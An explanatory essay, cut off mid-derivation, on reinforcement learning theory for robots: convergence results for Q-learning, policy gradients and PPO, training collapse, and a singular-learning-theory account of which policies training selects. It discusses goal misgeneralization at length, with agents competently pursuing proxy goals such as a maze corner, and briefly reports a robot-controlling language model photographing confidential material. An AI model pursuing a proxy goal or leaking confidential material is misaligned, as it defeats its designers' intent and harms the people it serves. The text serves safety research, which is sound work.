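# Limit behaviour and robustness guarantees for reinforcement learning in robotics, and what they reveal about learned goals

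## Reinforcement learning, robots and learned goals

Reinforcement learning is a method of training machines by trial and error. The machine acts, a rule called the reward scores the result, and an algorithm adjusts the machine so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. Engineers use it to make legged robots walk, humanoids keep their balance and robot arms fold laundry. These skills need too many small corrections to write by hand, so engineers write the reward and use training to produce the behaviour.

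Training produces a neural network with millions or billions of adjustable numbers. Nobody programmed its behaviour directly, and the score alone does not determine what it will do in situations that were absent from training. Some researchers study the training process to predict what kind of network it will produce. Others take a finished network and prove bounds on what the robot can do. It is an open question how much the two approaches together can reveal about what a robot is trying to achieve, and imprecise vocabulary makes that question harder to answer than it needs to be.

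### A cup of water

Suppose a robot arm has to move a cup of water to a mark at the far end of a table. *Auditing Robot Learning for Safety and Compliance during Deployment* (Bharadhwaj, 2021) uses nearly this task to discuss what trained robots get wrong.

The state is the whole situation at one moment, including the angles of the arm's joints, the position of the cup, the water in it and the laptop next to it. The arm's cameras and joint sensors supply only an observation, which is a partial and noisy view of the state. An action is one command to the motors. The policy is the rule that maps observations to actions, and in practice it is the neural network.

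The simplest reward for this task is +1 at the moment the cup stands on the mark and 0 at every other moment. The return is the sum of all rewards over an attempt, with later rewards counting for less:

$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \cdots$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is slightly below one. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a policy that delivers the cup at step 10 has a return of about 0.90, and one that takes until step 30 has a return of about 0.74. A policy's regret is the return of the best possible policy minus its own. If no policy can deliver the cup before step 10, the slower policy has a regret of about 0.16. Grippers slip and cups vary, so in practice both return and regret are averages over many attempts.

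### Why the reward is not the goal

The reward for the cup is obviously flawed, because an arm that spills water on the laptop along the way still gets the full +1, as Bharadhwaj points out. This is a mistake in the choice of reward, and a penalty for spills would partly fix it.

Another failure can occur even when the reward is perfect. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) studies a simulated mouse in a maze on a 15-by-15 grid. The mouse earns +1 for reaching a piece of cheese, which is what its designers want it to do. Each maze, with its own walls, starting point and cheese position, is called a level. In nearly every training level, the cheese is in the top-left corner. This makes "go to the corner" a proxy goal, because pursuing it produces nearly the same behaviour as pursuing "go to the cheese" during training, but different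 behaviour elsewhere. A level with the cheese outside the corner is usually a distinguishing level, meaning one in which pursuing the proxy lowers the return under the intended goal.

Suppose one training level in a thousand is a distinguishing level. A mouse that always runs to the corner loses at most 1 unit of reward on each of those, so its average regret is at most 0.001. Real training stops short of the best possible score, and if it stops within 0.001 of it, we cannot tell from the score whether the mouse seeks the corner or the cheese.

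During training, the reward determines how the algorithm changes the network. Once engineers freeze the network and deploy the robot, there is usually no reward signal, and the robot runs on whatever its network has become. So "the robot pursues its reward" is a hypothesis about the network, and the corner maze shows one way it can be false.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first demonstrations of this failure in trained agents, including a mouse trained in mazes where the cheese was always in the top-right corner. They define goal misgeneralization as occurring when an agent keeps its abilities in a new environment but earns little reward there and appears to optimize something other than the intended reward. They distinguish this from a capability failure, in which the mouse might get stuck against a wall. If the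 mouse instead navigates an unfamiliar maze flawlessly to an empty corner, it has kept its skill but used it to pursue the wrong goal. This is potentially worse, because a capable agent can reach far more bad outcomes than an incapable one.

Langosco and colleagues propose a test for whether a policy "appears to optimize" a goal. It compares two explanations of the path $\tau$ that the agent takes in the new environment. In the first, the agent pursues some goal, and $p_{\mathrm{agt}}(\tau)$ is the probability of the path averaged over many candidate goals, each weighted by its prior plausibility. In the second, the agent is a device that follows a fixed rule and pursues no goal, and $p_{\mathrm{dev}}(\tau)$ is the same average over such rules. A policy misgeneralizes its goal if its reward in the new environment is low and $p_{\mathrm{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\mathrm{dev}}(\tau)$ on average over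 its paths. Bayes' rule then ranks the candidate goals by how well each explains the path.

A "learned goal" here is the objective that best explains and predicts what the policy does, including outside training. The term does not imply that the policy has desires or that anything inside the network represents the goal. Which objective fits best also depends on which candidates researchers considered. Langosco and colleagues, and later *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), described agents in the platform game CoinRun that ran past the coin to the end of the level. "Move right" and "move to the tall wall" fitted the first observations equally well, until further experiments favoured "move right".

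There may also be no single answer. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) examines one of Langosco's maze networks, trained with the cheese always in a 5-by-5 region at the top right. It reports that the network headed for the top-right corner in some mazes and for the cheese in others.

### Three things called a limit

Theorists can mean at least three things when they describe what reinforcement learning does "in the limit", and a result about one may not hold for the others.

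They may mean the optimal policy, which has zero regret. In the maze, it takes a shortest route to the cheese in every level. The reward and the mazes fully define this policy, regardless of the training algorithm. A theorem about optimal policies therefore applies to a trained robot only if training produced an optimal policy.

Limit behaviour may mean the end point of training: what the policy tends to as data and updates grow without bound. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) trained a mouse agent with the cheese in the top-left corner in about a third of episodes and anywhere in the rest. At first the mouse moved up and left with equal probability. Later it reliably went to the top-left region, passing through the cheese if it could, and only after that did it learn to go straight to the cheese. If training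 had stopped at the middle stage, the mouse would still have been seeking the corner. Elliott and colleagues conclude that the agents training produces need not be optimal, because learning trades regret against the complexity of the policy.

Limit behaviour can also mean the long-run motion of a robot under a fixed policy, with the network frozen. A walking robot, for example, settles into a steady gait or falls over. Control engineers try to prove that a robot returns to its target state from every starting state in some region, called the region of attraction. Such a proof can be sound even when the target is wrong, as with the corner-seeking mouse, which reliably comes to rest in its corner.

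The word "attractor" adds to the confusion because it has two uses. In control engineering, it describes where a moving system settles. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, applies it to training runs. *Learning Theory*, AISI's undated call for research, lists among its open problems which attractors a training process has and how disturbances push a run towards or away from them.

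### What a guarantee has to state

A robustness guarantee has the general form "under assumptions $A$, for every case in the set $S$, the policy has property $P$ with probability at least $1 - \delta$." The claim that a policy is "provably safe" cannot be checked until $A$, $S$, $P$ and $\delta$ are all specified.

Training for minimax expected regret means minimising the policy's expected regret on the worst mix of levels, which an adversary picks after seeing the mouse's policy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy whose worst-case regret is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum also comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible expected return on any deployment mix of the same levels.

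The policy in this setting observes the whole level, so some policy is optimal in every level and the minimum worst-case regret is zero. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of that minimum has regret of at most $\varepsilon$ against the adversary's choice, and so against every other choice.

The guaranteed property is near-optimal expected return, and the set of cases is every distribution over the stated levels. There is no failure probability, but expected return is an average, so a single attempt can still go badly. The guarantee depends heavily on the assumptions that training found such a policy, that the designers can train in distinguishing levels, and that the reward is correct there. Current training methods sometimes miss such a policy when distinguishing levels are very rare. The strength of the guarantee also depends on $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the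 theorem permits a mouse that ignores any cheese more than about 460 steps away, because cheese at that distance is worth less than 0.01. No route in a 15-by-15 maze is that long, but routes in a warehouse could be.

The probability in a guarantee needs the same scrutiny. AISI notes that some proposed training schemes for AI systems come with a proof that a property such as honesty holds in a share $1 - \varepsilon$ of cases, and that this may not be enough where a single error does serious harm. A robot that makes 10,000 grasps a day, each with a 99.9 per cent guarantee of success, may still drop ten cups, and an adversary who can choose the circumstances may deliberately pick those in which it fails.

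In 2021 Bharadhwaj judged that machine learning offered weak guarantees or none about how a trained robot would behave in use. The stronger results he cited either needed structural assumptions about the environment or held only at convergence. Guarantees that hold only at convergence apply at the end of training and do not cover damage the robot does while it is still learning.

### Robot training in 2026

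Much of a modern robot's behaviour is learned without reward. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) surveys 89 works on the type of system that now dominates robot manipulation research. To build a vision-language-action model, engineers take a network trained on images and text from the web and train it further to output movements, mostly by imitation. People steer robots by remote control, and the network learns to reproduce their commands. Physical Intelligence used about 10,000 hours of robot data for its model π0, and NVIDIA added 20,000 hours of video filmed from a human's point of view for GR00T N1.7. According to ETV Bharat's *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026), Xiaomi gathered 100,000 hours of manipulation data for pretraining before it turned to recordings from real robots.

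Low-level movement is one of two places where reinforcement learning is used. Several of the humanoid and legged systems in the survey put a vision-language model on top of a separate controller that learned to walk, turn or squat by reinforcement learning. Simulation suits this training because a simulated fall doesn't damage anything. Jacobs reports in *A startup taught humanoid robots to retrieve packages, climb stairs, and unpack* that the start-up Flexion trains skills like opening doors and climbing stairs in simulation. Its chief executive told reporters that the company uses reinforcement learning throughout the system, including for planning.

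Reinforcement learning is also used for fine-tuning, after imitation has produced a policy that mostly works. *Reinforcement Learning for Real-Time Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) describes a large model that proposes short sequences of movements while a small, fast policy corrects them. On four tasks, including balancing a ball and kicking in table soccer, average success rose from 42 to 97 per cent with at most ten minutes of robot data. Such brief training gives the policy little chance to encounter a distinguishing level, where the intended goal and a proxy call for different behaviour.

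The boundary between imitation and reward is also becoming less clear. Physical Intelligence trained its later model π0.7 on failed and slow attempts too, with labels that mark their quality. The company reports that this one generalist matches its earlier specialists, each fine-tuned by reinforcement learning, at laundry, espresso and box building (The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* covers the release). Judgements of quality still shape the policy, but through labels on the data. Theorems that assume a policy maximises return do not obviously apply to a robot trained this way.

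High scores are weak evidence of how a policy will behave outside the test scenes. Kadam and Parsa report that two models with over 90 per cent success on LIBERO, a standard simulated benchmark, fell to 0 per cent once testers moved the objects slightly. In another set of tests, many models largely ignored the instruction. This second result looks like the corner maze, since a policy can score well without using the instruction when the scene already shows what the task is. A success rate of zero could mean that the robot has lost its skill or that it is competently doing the wrong thing, and someone has to look at what it did to tell which.

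### Who has asked for this research

Garrett Baker, an independent researcher, proposed to study how values develop in reinforcement learning agents during training. He reasoned that arguments for catastrophe from AI rest on systems having values that differ from ours, and that nobody has a tested theory of where a system's values come from. He thought existing work was either all theory or all experiment, and that the two rarely informed each other. He wanted to build mathematical models that make predictions about real training runs by extending singular learning theory, a theory of how networks learn from labelled examples, to learning from reward. Elliott and colleagues have now made such an extension and tested it in a small grid world.

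AISI's call is broader and covers AI systems in general. Engineers choose settings such as the learning rate and the order of the data, but nobody can yet predict what kind of network these choices will produce. Two training runs with the same architecture can produce qualitatively different networks. A usable theory would let developers intervene during training, before harm is done and before they have spent the money, instead of waiting to examine the finished network. AISI says reinforcement learning adds a further difficulty because the policy's behaviour determines what data it receives next. For example, a mouse that has started running to the corner collects more and more experience of corners.

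The Physical AI Safety Institute, a new organisation that aims to build a research field around robots, argued in 2026 that safety work on language models does not automatically carry over to robots. Robot models learn from different data and often have separate components that generate motion, so restrictions trained into a chatbot may not hold when the same kind of network controls a robot. The institute gives the example of a language model that would keep a secret in conversation but, when steering a robot, photographed confidential material for a user who asked. A single case is weak evidence, and the institute acknowledges early evidence that some methods for inspecting and steering language models do work on robot models. The evidence supports the narrower claim that researchers have to test each method again on robots before relying on it there.

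## What the training process converges to

Whether training converges to the optimal policy depends on the algorithm, especially on how it stores what it has learned. The strongest theorems apply to algorithms that use a table.

### Q-learning with a table

Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, keeps one table entry for every pair of a state and an action. The entry $Q(s,a)$ estimates the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each step the algorithm corrects a single entry:

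$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{b} Q(s',b) - Q(s,a)\right]$$

Here $r$ is the reward just received, $s'$ is the state the agent reached, and $\alpha$ is the learning rate, which scales the correction. The term in brackets is the difference between the new estimate and the old one. The new estimate is based partly on other estimates, a practice called bootstrapping.

The mouse in the maze starts with a table full of zeros, with $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 0.99$. The first time it steps onto the cheese, the entry for that step rises from 0 to 0.5. The next time it takes the step before that one, that earlier step's entry rises to about 0.25. Value spreads backwards from the cheese one cell at a time.

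*Q-Learning* (Watkins and Dayan, 1992) proved that every entry in the algorithm's table of action values converges to its optimal value with probability 1. The proof requires bounded rewards and an agent that tries every action in every state infinitely often. For each state-action pair, the learning rates must also add up to infinity while their squares add up to a finite number, as with rates of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. The condition on the rates lets the algorithm recover from any bad starting value, and the condition on their squares makes the noise average out. Engineers often use a constant learning rate, which fails the second condition, so in a noisy environment the entries keep fluctuating around their optimal values.

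Watkins and Dayan's convergence proof for Q-learning turns the agent's history into a card game. Each experience is written on a card, and a player works down the deck from the top, replaying an old experience when its card matches the current state and action and a biased coin comes up heads. Watkins and Dayan show that the agent's table of values after $n$ steps exactly matches the optimal values of the game with $n$ cards. As the deck grows, the game's transition probabilities and rewards approach those of the real environment, so its optimal values do too.

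Tsitsiklis (1994), in *Asynchronous Stochastic Approximation and Q-Learning*, reached the same conclusion from weaker conditions. His proof uses the fact that one exact update of the whole table multiplies its largest error by at most $\gamma$. It covers agents that choose what to explore based on past experience, as practical learners do, whereas the earlier proof implicitly ruled them out.

Suppose again that one training level in a thousand is a distinguishing level, and that the mouse keeps meeting those levels forever. The theorem covers them as well, so a table that sends the mouse to the empty corner cannot be the limit. In a maze that never comes up in training, the entries keep their starting values, which contain no information about where to go. A table carries nothing over from one maze to another, including a wrong goal, so goal misgeneralization requires a learner that generalizes.

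Robots also need a function approximator, because they have too many state-action pairs to try individually. If the range of each joint in a seven-joint arm is divided into just ten positions, and each joint has three possible commands, there are $10^7 \times 3^7$, or about 22 billion, state-action pairs, not counting joint speeds or the cup's position. At 50 commands per second, trying each pair once would take about 14 years, and some of those commands would break the arm.

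### One weight for two states

The alternative to a table is function approximation, in which a formula with adjustable weights computes the values, so experience in one state also changes the estimates for others. Today the formula is usually a neural network. Watkins had already noticed that Q-learning may fail to converge without a table, and a two-state example shows how badly it can fail.

Let a single weight $w$ represent the value of both states: $w$ for the first and $2w$ for the second. The agent moves from the first to the second, and the reward is zero. Suppose $w = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$. The old estimate for the first state is 1 and the fresh one is $0.9 \times 2 = 1.8$, so the algorithm raises $w$ to close the gap. But this raises the value of the second state twice as fast, and the gap widens. Each update on the first state gives

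$$w \leftarrow w + \alpha(2\gamma - 1)\,w$$

With $\alpha = 0.1$, every update multiplies $w$ by 1.08. After 100 updates, $w$ is about 2,200 times its original size, although no reward has appeared. A smaller learning rate only slows this growth, because the factor exceeds one for every positive $\alpha$ when $\gamma$ is above 0.5.

The weight grows because the agent updates only the first state. Suppose the second state leads to the end of the episode, still without reward, and the agent updates that state too. This second update pulls $2w$ towards zero and multiplies $w$ by $1 - 4\alpha = 0.6$. A full pass through both states then multiplies $w$ by about 0.65, so the weight shrinks towards zero, its correct value.

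An agent that learns from its own current behaviour gets the second update whenever it gets the first. Off-policy learning, in which the agent learns about one policy from data produced by another, lacks this protection. Researchers call the combination of function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy learning the deadly triad.

The weights can diverge even when the agent visits every state equally often. A counterexample that goes back to Baird (1995), in *Residual Algorithms*, shows this. The textbook version has seven states and eight weights. The estimated value of state $i$ is $2w_i + w_8$ for the first six states and $w_7 + 2w_8$ for the seventh. The first action leads to the seventh state, and the second leads to one of the first six at random. The agent picks the second action six times out of seven, but it is trying to learn the value of always picking the first. All rewards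 are zero, so weights of zero would be exactly right. Yet with a step size of 0.01 and a discount of 0.99, the weights grow without bound. The eight weights can represent any set of values for the seven states, so the divergence does not happen because the formula is too simple.

Robot training is often deliberately off-policy. Data from physical robots are hard to collect, so algorithms such as soft actor-critic (SAC) store old experience and reuse it long after the policy has changed.

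### What survives with linear formulas

Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1997), in *An Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation*, studied when bootstrapped estimates converge. They considered an easier task than Q-learning, evaluating one fixed policy, and estimated the value of each state as a weighted sum of fixed features. The weights converge with probability 1 to a unique point if the agent updates them along the path it actually travels, but they can diverge if a designer samples states at frequencies unrelated to the system's own motion.

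Even when the simplest version of the algorithm converges, its error at the limit is only guaranteed to be at most $1/(1-\gamma)$ times the smallest error that any choice of weights could achieve. For $\gamma = 0.99$ that is a factor of 100, though the paper gives a tighter bound of about 7 in a footnote.

The guarantee does not hold for nonlinear formulas. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy built an example with three states, no rewards and one adjustable parameter. The possible estimates lie along a spiral, and learning keeps moving the estimate outwards even though the agent samples states correctly. They called the example contrived and left open whether neural networks could behave this way. Their convergence proof also assumes a fixed policy, but a robot in training changes its policy as it learns.

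Once the policy moves too, convergence to a point may be too much to ask. Gordon, in *Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation Converges to a Region*, showed for two related algorithms that the weights may oscillate but cannot leave a bounded region. Liu, Xie and Zhang (2025), in *Linear Q-Learning Does Not Diverge in L^2*, now have a similar result for linear Q-learning, which researchers had widely expected to blow up. They build on a 2024 proof by Meyn that the weights eventually stay bounded, and add how fast this happens. For learning rates that fall as $\alpha/(t+t_0)$, after enough steps,

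$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert w_t\rVert^2 \le \frac{B_1}{(t+t_0)^{B_2\alpha}}\,\lVert w_0\rVert^2 + B_3$$

The first term decays to zero over time, leaving the constant $B_3$. The weights therefore end up, on average, within some fixed distance of zero, but the bound does not determine where within that distance. When the values are stored in a table, the same paper proves convergence to the optimal values.

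The result requires a specific exploration policy. The agent acts at random with a small probability $\varepsilon$ and otherwise favours actions with high estimated values, though this preference stops sharpening once the weights grow large. This keeps the data close to what the agent would collect if it always chose the action with the highest estimate. The theorem doesn't cover Baird's counterexample because the agent there follows a fixed policy regardless of what it learns.

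Bounded weights do little to make behaviour predictable, because the weights can keep moving within the bounded region and the policy can keep switching with them. Older counterexamples include value-based methods that either diverge or swing between the best and worst possible policies, even with unlimited training time and slowly shrinking learning rates. The goal of a robot trained this way would depend on when training stopped.

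Liu and colleagues list four earlier analyses of Q-learning with neural networks. Two assume the data come from a policy that is already close to optimal, and a third assumes independent samples from a fixed distribution. A robot that cannot yet stand when training begins meets neither condition. The fourth lets the agent explore with its own policy, but changes the algorithm by adding stored experience and a slowly updated second copy of the network. Engineers use both additions in practice, so this analysis is the closest of the four to real training.

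### Adjusting the policy directly

Policy-gradient methods change the policy itself in whatever direction raises the return. In the simplest case the policy is again a table, with a score $\theta(s,a)$ for every pair, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities: the probability of an action is proportional to $e^{\theta(s,a)}$. The slope of the return with respect to one score is

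$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\; d(s)\;\pi(a\mid s)\;A(s,a)$$

where $d(s)$ is the discounted share of time that the policy spends in state $s$, $\pi(a\mid s)$ is the probability of the action, and the advantage $A(s,a)$ measures how much better the action is than the policy's average choice there.

The return is not a simple single-peaked function of these scores, but gradient ascent still avoids getting stuck on lower peaks. Agarwal and colleagues proved that, with exact gradients and a learning rate of at most $(1-\gamma)^3/8$ (one eight-millionth for $\gamma = 0.99$), the policy's value converges to the optimum in every state. The survey *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control* (2023) sets out this result. Mei and colleagues, in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020), showed that the shortfall after $t$ updates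 shrinks in proportion to $1/t$. The proofs require every state to have some chance of being the starting state. Engineers can come close to this in simulation by starting the robot in random poses, but it's much harder with a real machine.

How long the convergence takes is another matter. Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, constructed problems in which the method needs on the order of

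$$\frac{1}{\eta}\,|S|^{\,2^{\Omega(1/(1-\gamma))}}$$

steps, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $|S|$ the number of states. The exponent itself grows exponentially with $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is roughly how many steps ahead the agent looks. These problems have discounts above 0.96 and a very large number of states. The slope formula shows the cause, because it contains $\pi(a\mid s)$. Once the probability of the best action has sunk to one in a million, the push towards that action is a million times weaker as well. This is compatible with the $1/t$ result, since the constant in front of $1/t$ can be astronomically large.

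So a mouse that learns early to run to the corner could keep the habit for any practical length of training, even though in theory it is guaranteed to lose it eventually. Li and colleagues designed their problems to make convergence slow, and training may converge much faster in ordinary mazes. Still, a proof about the limit is not evidence that a given run has come close to it.

A penalty that keeps every probability away from zero removes the exponential. The number of steps is then at most of order

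$$\frac{|S|^2|A|^2}{(1-\gamma)^6\varepsilon^2}$$

times a factor for how poorly the starting states cover the places that the best policy visits. Here $|A|$ is the number of actions and $\varepsilon$ the shortfall that one is willing to accept. For a single maze with 225 cells and four actions, with $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, this comes to about $8 \times 10^{19}$. Worst-case bounds are usually pessimistic, but nobody could plan a training run with this one.

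### Balancing as a test case

The theory works well for one continuous control problem, the linear-quadratic regulator. In this problem, the next state is a linear function of the current state and the command, and the cost is the sum of squared deviations from the target and squared commands. Engineers use it to hold a machine near a balanced posture, where small motions are nearly linear. Fazel, Ge and colleagues (2018) proved in *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods for the Linear Quadratic Regulator* that policy gradients reach the global optimum for this problem, even though the cost is not a convex function of the controller's parameters. The data and computation required grow only polynomially with the relevant quantities.

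A one-dimensional version fits on a napkin. Suppose a robot's lean $x$ grows by 20 per cent per step unless a motor pushes back, so that $x_{t+1} = 1.2\,x_t + u_t$, and let the controller be $u_t = -k x_t$. Starting from a lean of 1 and charging $x^2 + u^2$ at every step, the total cost is

$$J(k) = \frac{1 + k^2}{1 - (1.2 - k)^2}$$

for $k$ between 0.2 and 2.2. Its single minimum is at $k \approx 0.79$, and gradient descent with small enough steps finds it from anywhere in that range. With $k = 0.1$ the robot falls over, the total cost is infinite and there is no slope to follow. Training therefore has to start from a controller that already keeps the robot upright, however clumsily.

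The best $k$ is the same for a slight lean and a large one, so training on small wobbles gives the right controller for big ones, and nothing here corresponds to a distinguishing level. This follows from the linear dynamics, which have no counterpart in the maze. *Policy Gradient Converges to the Globally Optimal Policy for Nearly Linear-Quadratic Regulators* (2023) extends the convergence result to nearly linear systems. Walking probably isn't close enough to linear, because the forces on a leg change abruptly each time the foot hits the ground.

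### PPO and neural networks

Engineers commonly train walking robots with proximal policy optimization (PPO), an actor-critic method. The actor network is the policy, and the critic network estimates values that help judge the actor's choices. PPO collects a batch of experience and trains on it several times in small portions. For each action in the batch, it divides the action's probability under the new policy by its probability under the old one. Once this ratio has moved more than a set amount from 1, often 20 per cent, in the direction that improves the training objective, moving it further adds nothing to the objective. This limit, called clipping, is meant to keep the policy from changing too much in response to one batch.

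PPO is about nine years old, but Döring, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) still describe its convergence as widely open in *An Approximate Ascent Approach To Prove Convergence of PPO*. After the first update on a batch, the policy no longer matches the one that gathered the data, so later gradient estimates are biased. Döring and colleagues partly resolve the convergence question by showing how to control the accumulated bias and treating the whole procedure as approximate gradient ascent, which lets them prove a convergence theorem under the field's standard assumptions. Gradient ascent generally leads to a point where the gradient is zero, but with a neural network that point need not be the best policy.

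Some results do prove convergence to the global optimum. Boyi Liu and colleagues proved it for a neural version of PPO in 2019. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) proves it for PPO without clipping, but the paper is about the later training stages of pretrained models, not robots. Its proof requires that some setting of the parameters reproduce an idealised update exactly.

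The conditions in such proofs can be impossible to check. *Distributed Neural Policy Gradient Algorithm for Global Convergence* (2025) shows that, for several agents learning over a network, a policy at which training comes to rest is globally optimal if a certain function lies in a given class. That function includes the ratio of how often the optimal policy visits each situation to how often the learned policy does, so checking the condition requires already knowing the optimal policy. For a mouse that hardly ever leaves its route to the corner, the ratio also becomes enormous on the cells that lead to the cheese, so the condition is least plausible in the case where we would want to use the theorem.

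### When training goes on too long

Prolonged training can seriously harm a neural network policy's performance, although a convergence theorem suggests that extra training is at worst unnecessary. Dohare and colleagues showed in 2023 that PPO's performance can collapse if training continues for long enough. *Weight Clipping for Deep Continual and Reinforcement Learning* (2024) repeated the experiment with a standard implementation and default settings. Scores declined gradually in several tasks from MuJoCo, a physics simulator used for robot-like bodies, while other tasks showed no collapse. As the scores fell, each new policy differed more and more from the one before. Capping the size of the network's weights kept these changes small, and performance continued to improve.

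*No Representation, No Trust* (2024) found the same in video games. On the Atari game Phoenix, PPO, using its originally published, carefully tuned settings, collapsed once training ran to 200 million steps.

Loss of plasticity, in which the network gradually becomes worse at learning from new data, is a popular but incomplete explanation for collapse. It matters more in reinforcement learning than in ordinary image classification because the policy keeps changing the data on which it trains. But on Phoenix, the critic in the run that did not collapse had lost more of its capacity to learn by the end than the critics in the runs that did.

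*Manifold Percolation* (2025) reports a PPO run on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, that performed best early on and collapsed after epoch 180, although the reward function stayed the same. The run was a baseline for the paper's proposed fix and covered a single task, so it shows that collapse still occurs but is weak evidence of how often.

Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) later looked for causes of plasticity loss in *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*. They studied the form of PPO that is standard for motor commands, in which the network outputs an average command and the algorithm adds random variation with standard deviation $\sigma$ so that the robot tries different actions. They found that $\sigma$ significantly affects how much plasticity the network loses.

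A simple calculation suggests that $\sigma$ matters. Suppose the robot tries a command one standard deviation above the mean, and an update then moves the mean 0.1 units towards that command. If $\sigma = 1$, the command's probability density rises by about 10 per cent, which is within PPO's usual limit. If $\sigma = 0.1$, it rises by about 65 per cent. As the robot becomes more certain of its movements and $\sigma$ shrinks, the same change in the network's output has a much larger effect on the policy.

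*The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity* (2026) proposes two causes of plasticity loss and uses them to derive a remedy that reweights training samples. It reports that the remedy improves stability and performance with three base algorithms, including SAC, on MuJoCo, Atari and the DeepMind Control Suite, another set of simulated bodies.

These experiments measured only scores, so they don't show whether a declining policy loses its skill or starts to pursue something else. They are evidence against assuming that a deployed robot's policy is close to the one its training would converge to. Engineers stop a run when the results look good, or go back to the best saved copy. Stopping early can leave a robot with a proxy goal, as it would have with Elliott and colleagues' mouse.

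Real robots also have noisy sensors, which most of this research leaves out. Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, trained SAC on three DeepMind Control tasks and added controlled amounts of noise to observations and actions. Methods that preserve plasticity helped on the two harder tasks, and helped more as the observations became noisier. Combining these methods did not always improve results. At every level of observation noise, periodically resetting the network worked better alone than with layer normalization, which rescales the signals inside the network.

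They found that plasticity loss was most pronounced early in training, and that in the most difficult noisy settings the main problem was instead unstable learning of bootstrapped value estimates. Neither finding fits the picture of a network that gradually loses its ability to learn. The instability arises in the same part of the algorithm that inflates $w$ in the two-state example.

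## How training chooses among policies that earn similar reward

Many policies can earn the same highest return in the situations that come up in training. For example, on an open grid with the cheese four cells to the left of the mouse and three cells above it, there are 35 shortest routes, and a mouse that picks among them in any proportion has zero regret. The reward also doesn't constrain what a robot does in states that training never reaches. Real training stops short of the optimum, so it can also produce policies that score slightly worse.

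So something besides the reward must determine which policy training produces. This is commonly called inductive bias, and AISI counts the optimiser, the network's architecture and the training curriculum among its sources. AISI argues that these biases govern how a system acts in new situations more than the training score does. Theorists have worked out two cases in some detail. Singular learning theory describes how a simple policy can persist even though a better one exists, and research on linear control describes what a controller does from starting states absent from training.

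### Turning regret into probability

Singular learning theory began with Watanabe's work on models that learn from data without rewards. It describes Bayesian learning, which spreads probability over all settings of a model's weights and updates it as data come in. In classical statistics, the probability eventually gathers in a bell curve around one best setting. Neural networks violate the assumptions behind that result, because many settings can produce the same behaviour. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) explains that researchers apply the theory to ordinary networks by modelling a training run as if it were Bayesian learning, deriving predictions, and testing them on networks trained by gradient descent.

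Rewards don't fit into this scheme directly. A model can make a label more or less probable, but a reward is just a number. Elliott and colleagues bridge the gap with a rule from control theory that makes probability proportional to $e^{-\text{cost}}$. The cost $g(\tau)$ of an attempt $\tau$ is the best expected return from its starting state minus the return that the agent actually got. For a network with weights $w$, the estimated regret averages these costs over $n$ recorded attempts, each multiplied by a correction $\rho_i$:

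$$G_n(w) = \frac{\rho_1\, g(\tau_1) + \cdots + \rho_n\, g(\tau_n)}{n}$$

The correction $\rho_i$ is the probability that an agent with weights $w$ produces attempt $\tau_i$, divided by the same probability for the agent that made the attempt. It is needed because a different policy, often an earlier one, collected the data. The physics of the environment contributes the same factor to both probabilities, so that factor cancels and only the probabilities of the actions remain.

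The generalized posterior, the probability of each setting of the weights given the data $D_n$, is then

$$p(w \mid D_n) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\phi(w)\,e^{-nG_n(w)}$$

where $\phi(w)$ is the probability before any data and $Z$ makes the total equal one. Suppose two settings start out equally probable and one has 0.01 more regret. After 1,000 attempts it is $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times less probable than the other. A worse policy can still hold most of the probability, but only if vastly more settings produce it.

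### How the LLC measures simplicity

The local learning coefficient (LLC) measures how many settings produce nearly the same regret. Around a setting $w_0$ where regret has a local minimum, some volume of settings has regret within $\varepsilon$ of that minimum. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, this volume shrinks roughly in proportion to $\varepsilon^{\lambda}$, where $\lambda$ is the LLC.

An example with two weights, $a$ and $b$, shows how this works. If the regret is $a^2 + b^2$, the settings whose regret is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum form a disc with area $\pi\varepsilon$, so $\lambda = 1$. If the regret is $a^2$ and $b$ makes no difference, they form a strip whose width is proportional to $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, so $\lambda = 1/2$. For $\varepsilon = 0.0001$ and weights between −1 and 1, the strip has about 127 times the area of the disc. A policy with a low LLC is simple in the sense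 that training has to get fewer things exactly right.

Data gradually reduce the advantage of a large volume. After $n$ attempts the factor $e^{-nG_n}$ is close to zero except where regret is within about $1/n$ of its minimum, and the volume of that region is proportional to $n^{-\lambda}$. Adding up the posterior's unnormalised weight over a neighbourhood $U$ of $w_0$ and taking the negative logarithm gives the free energy formula:

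$$F_n(U) \approx n\,G_n(w_0) + \lambda(U)\log n$$

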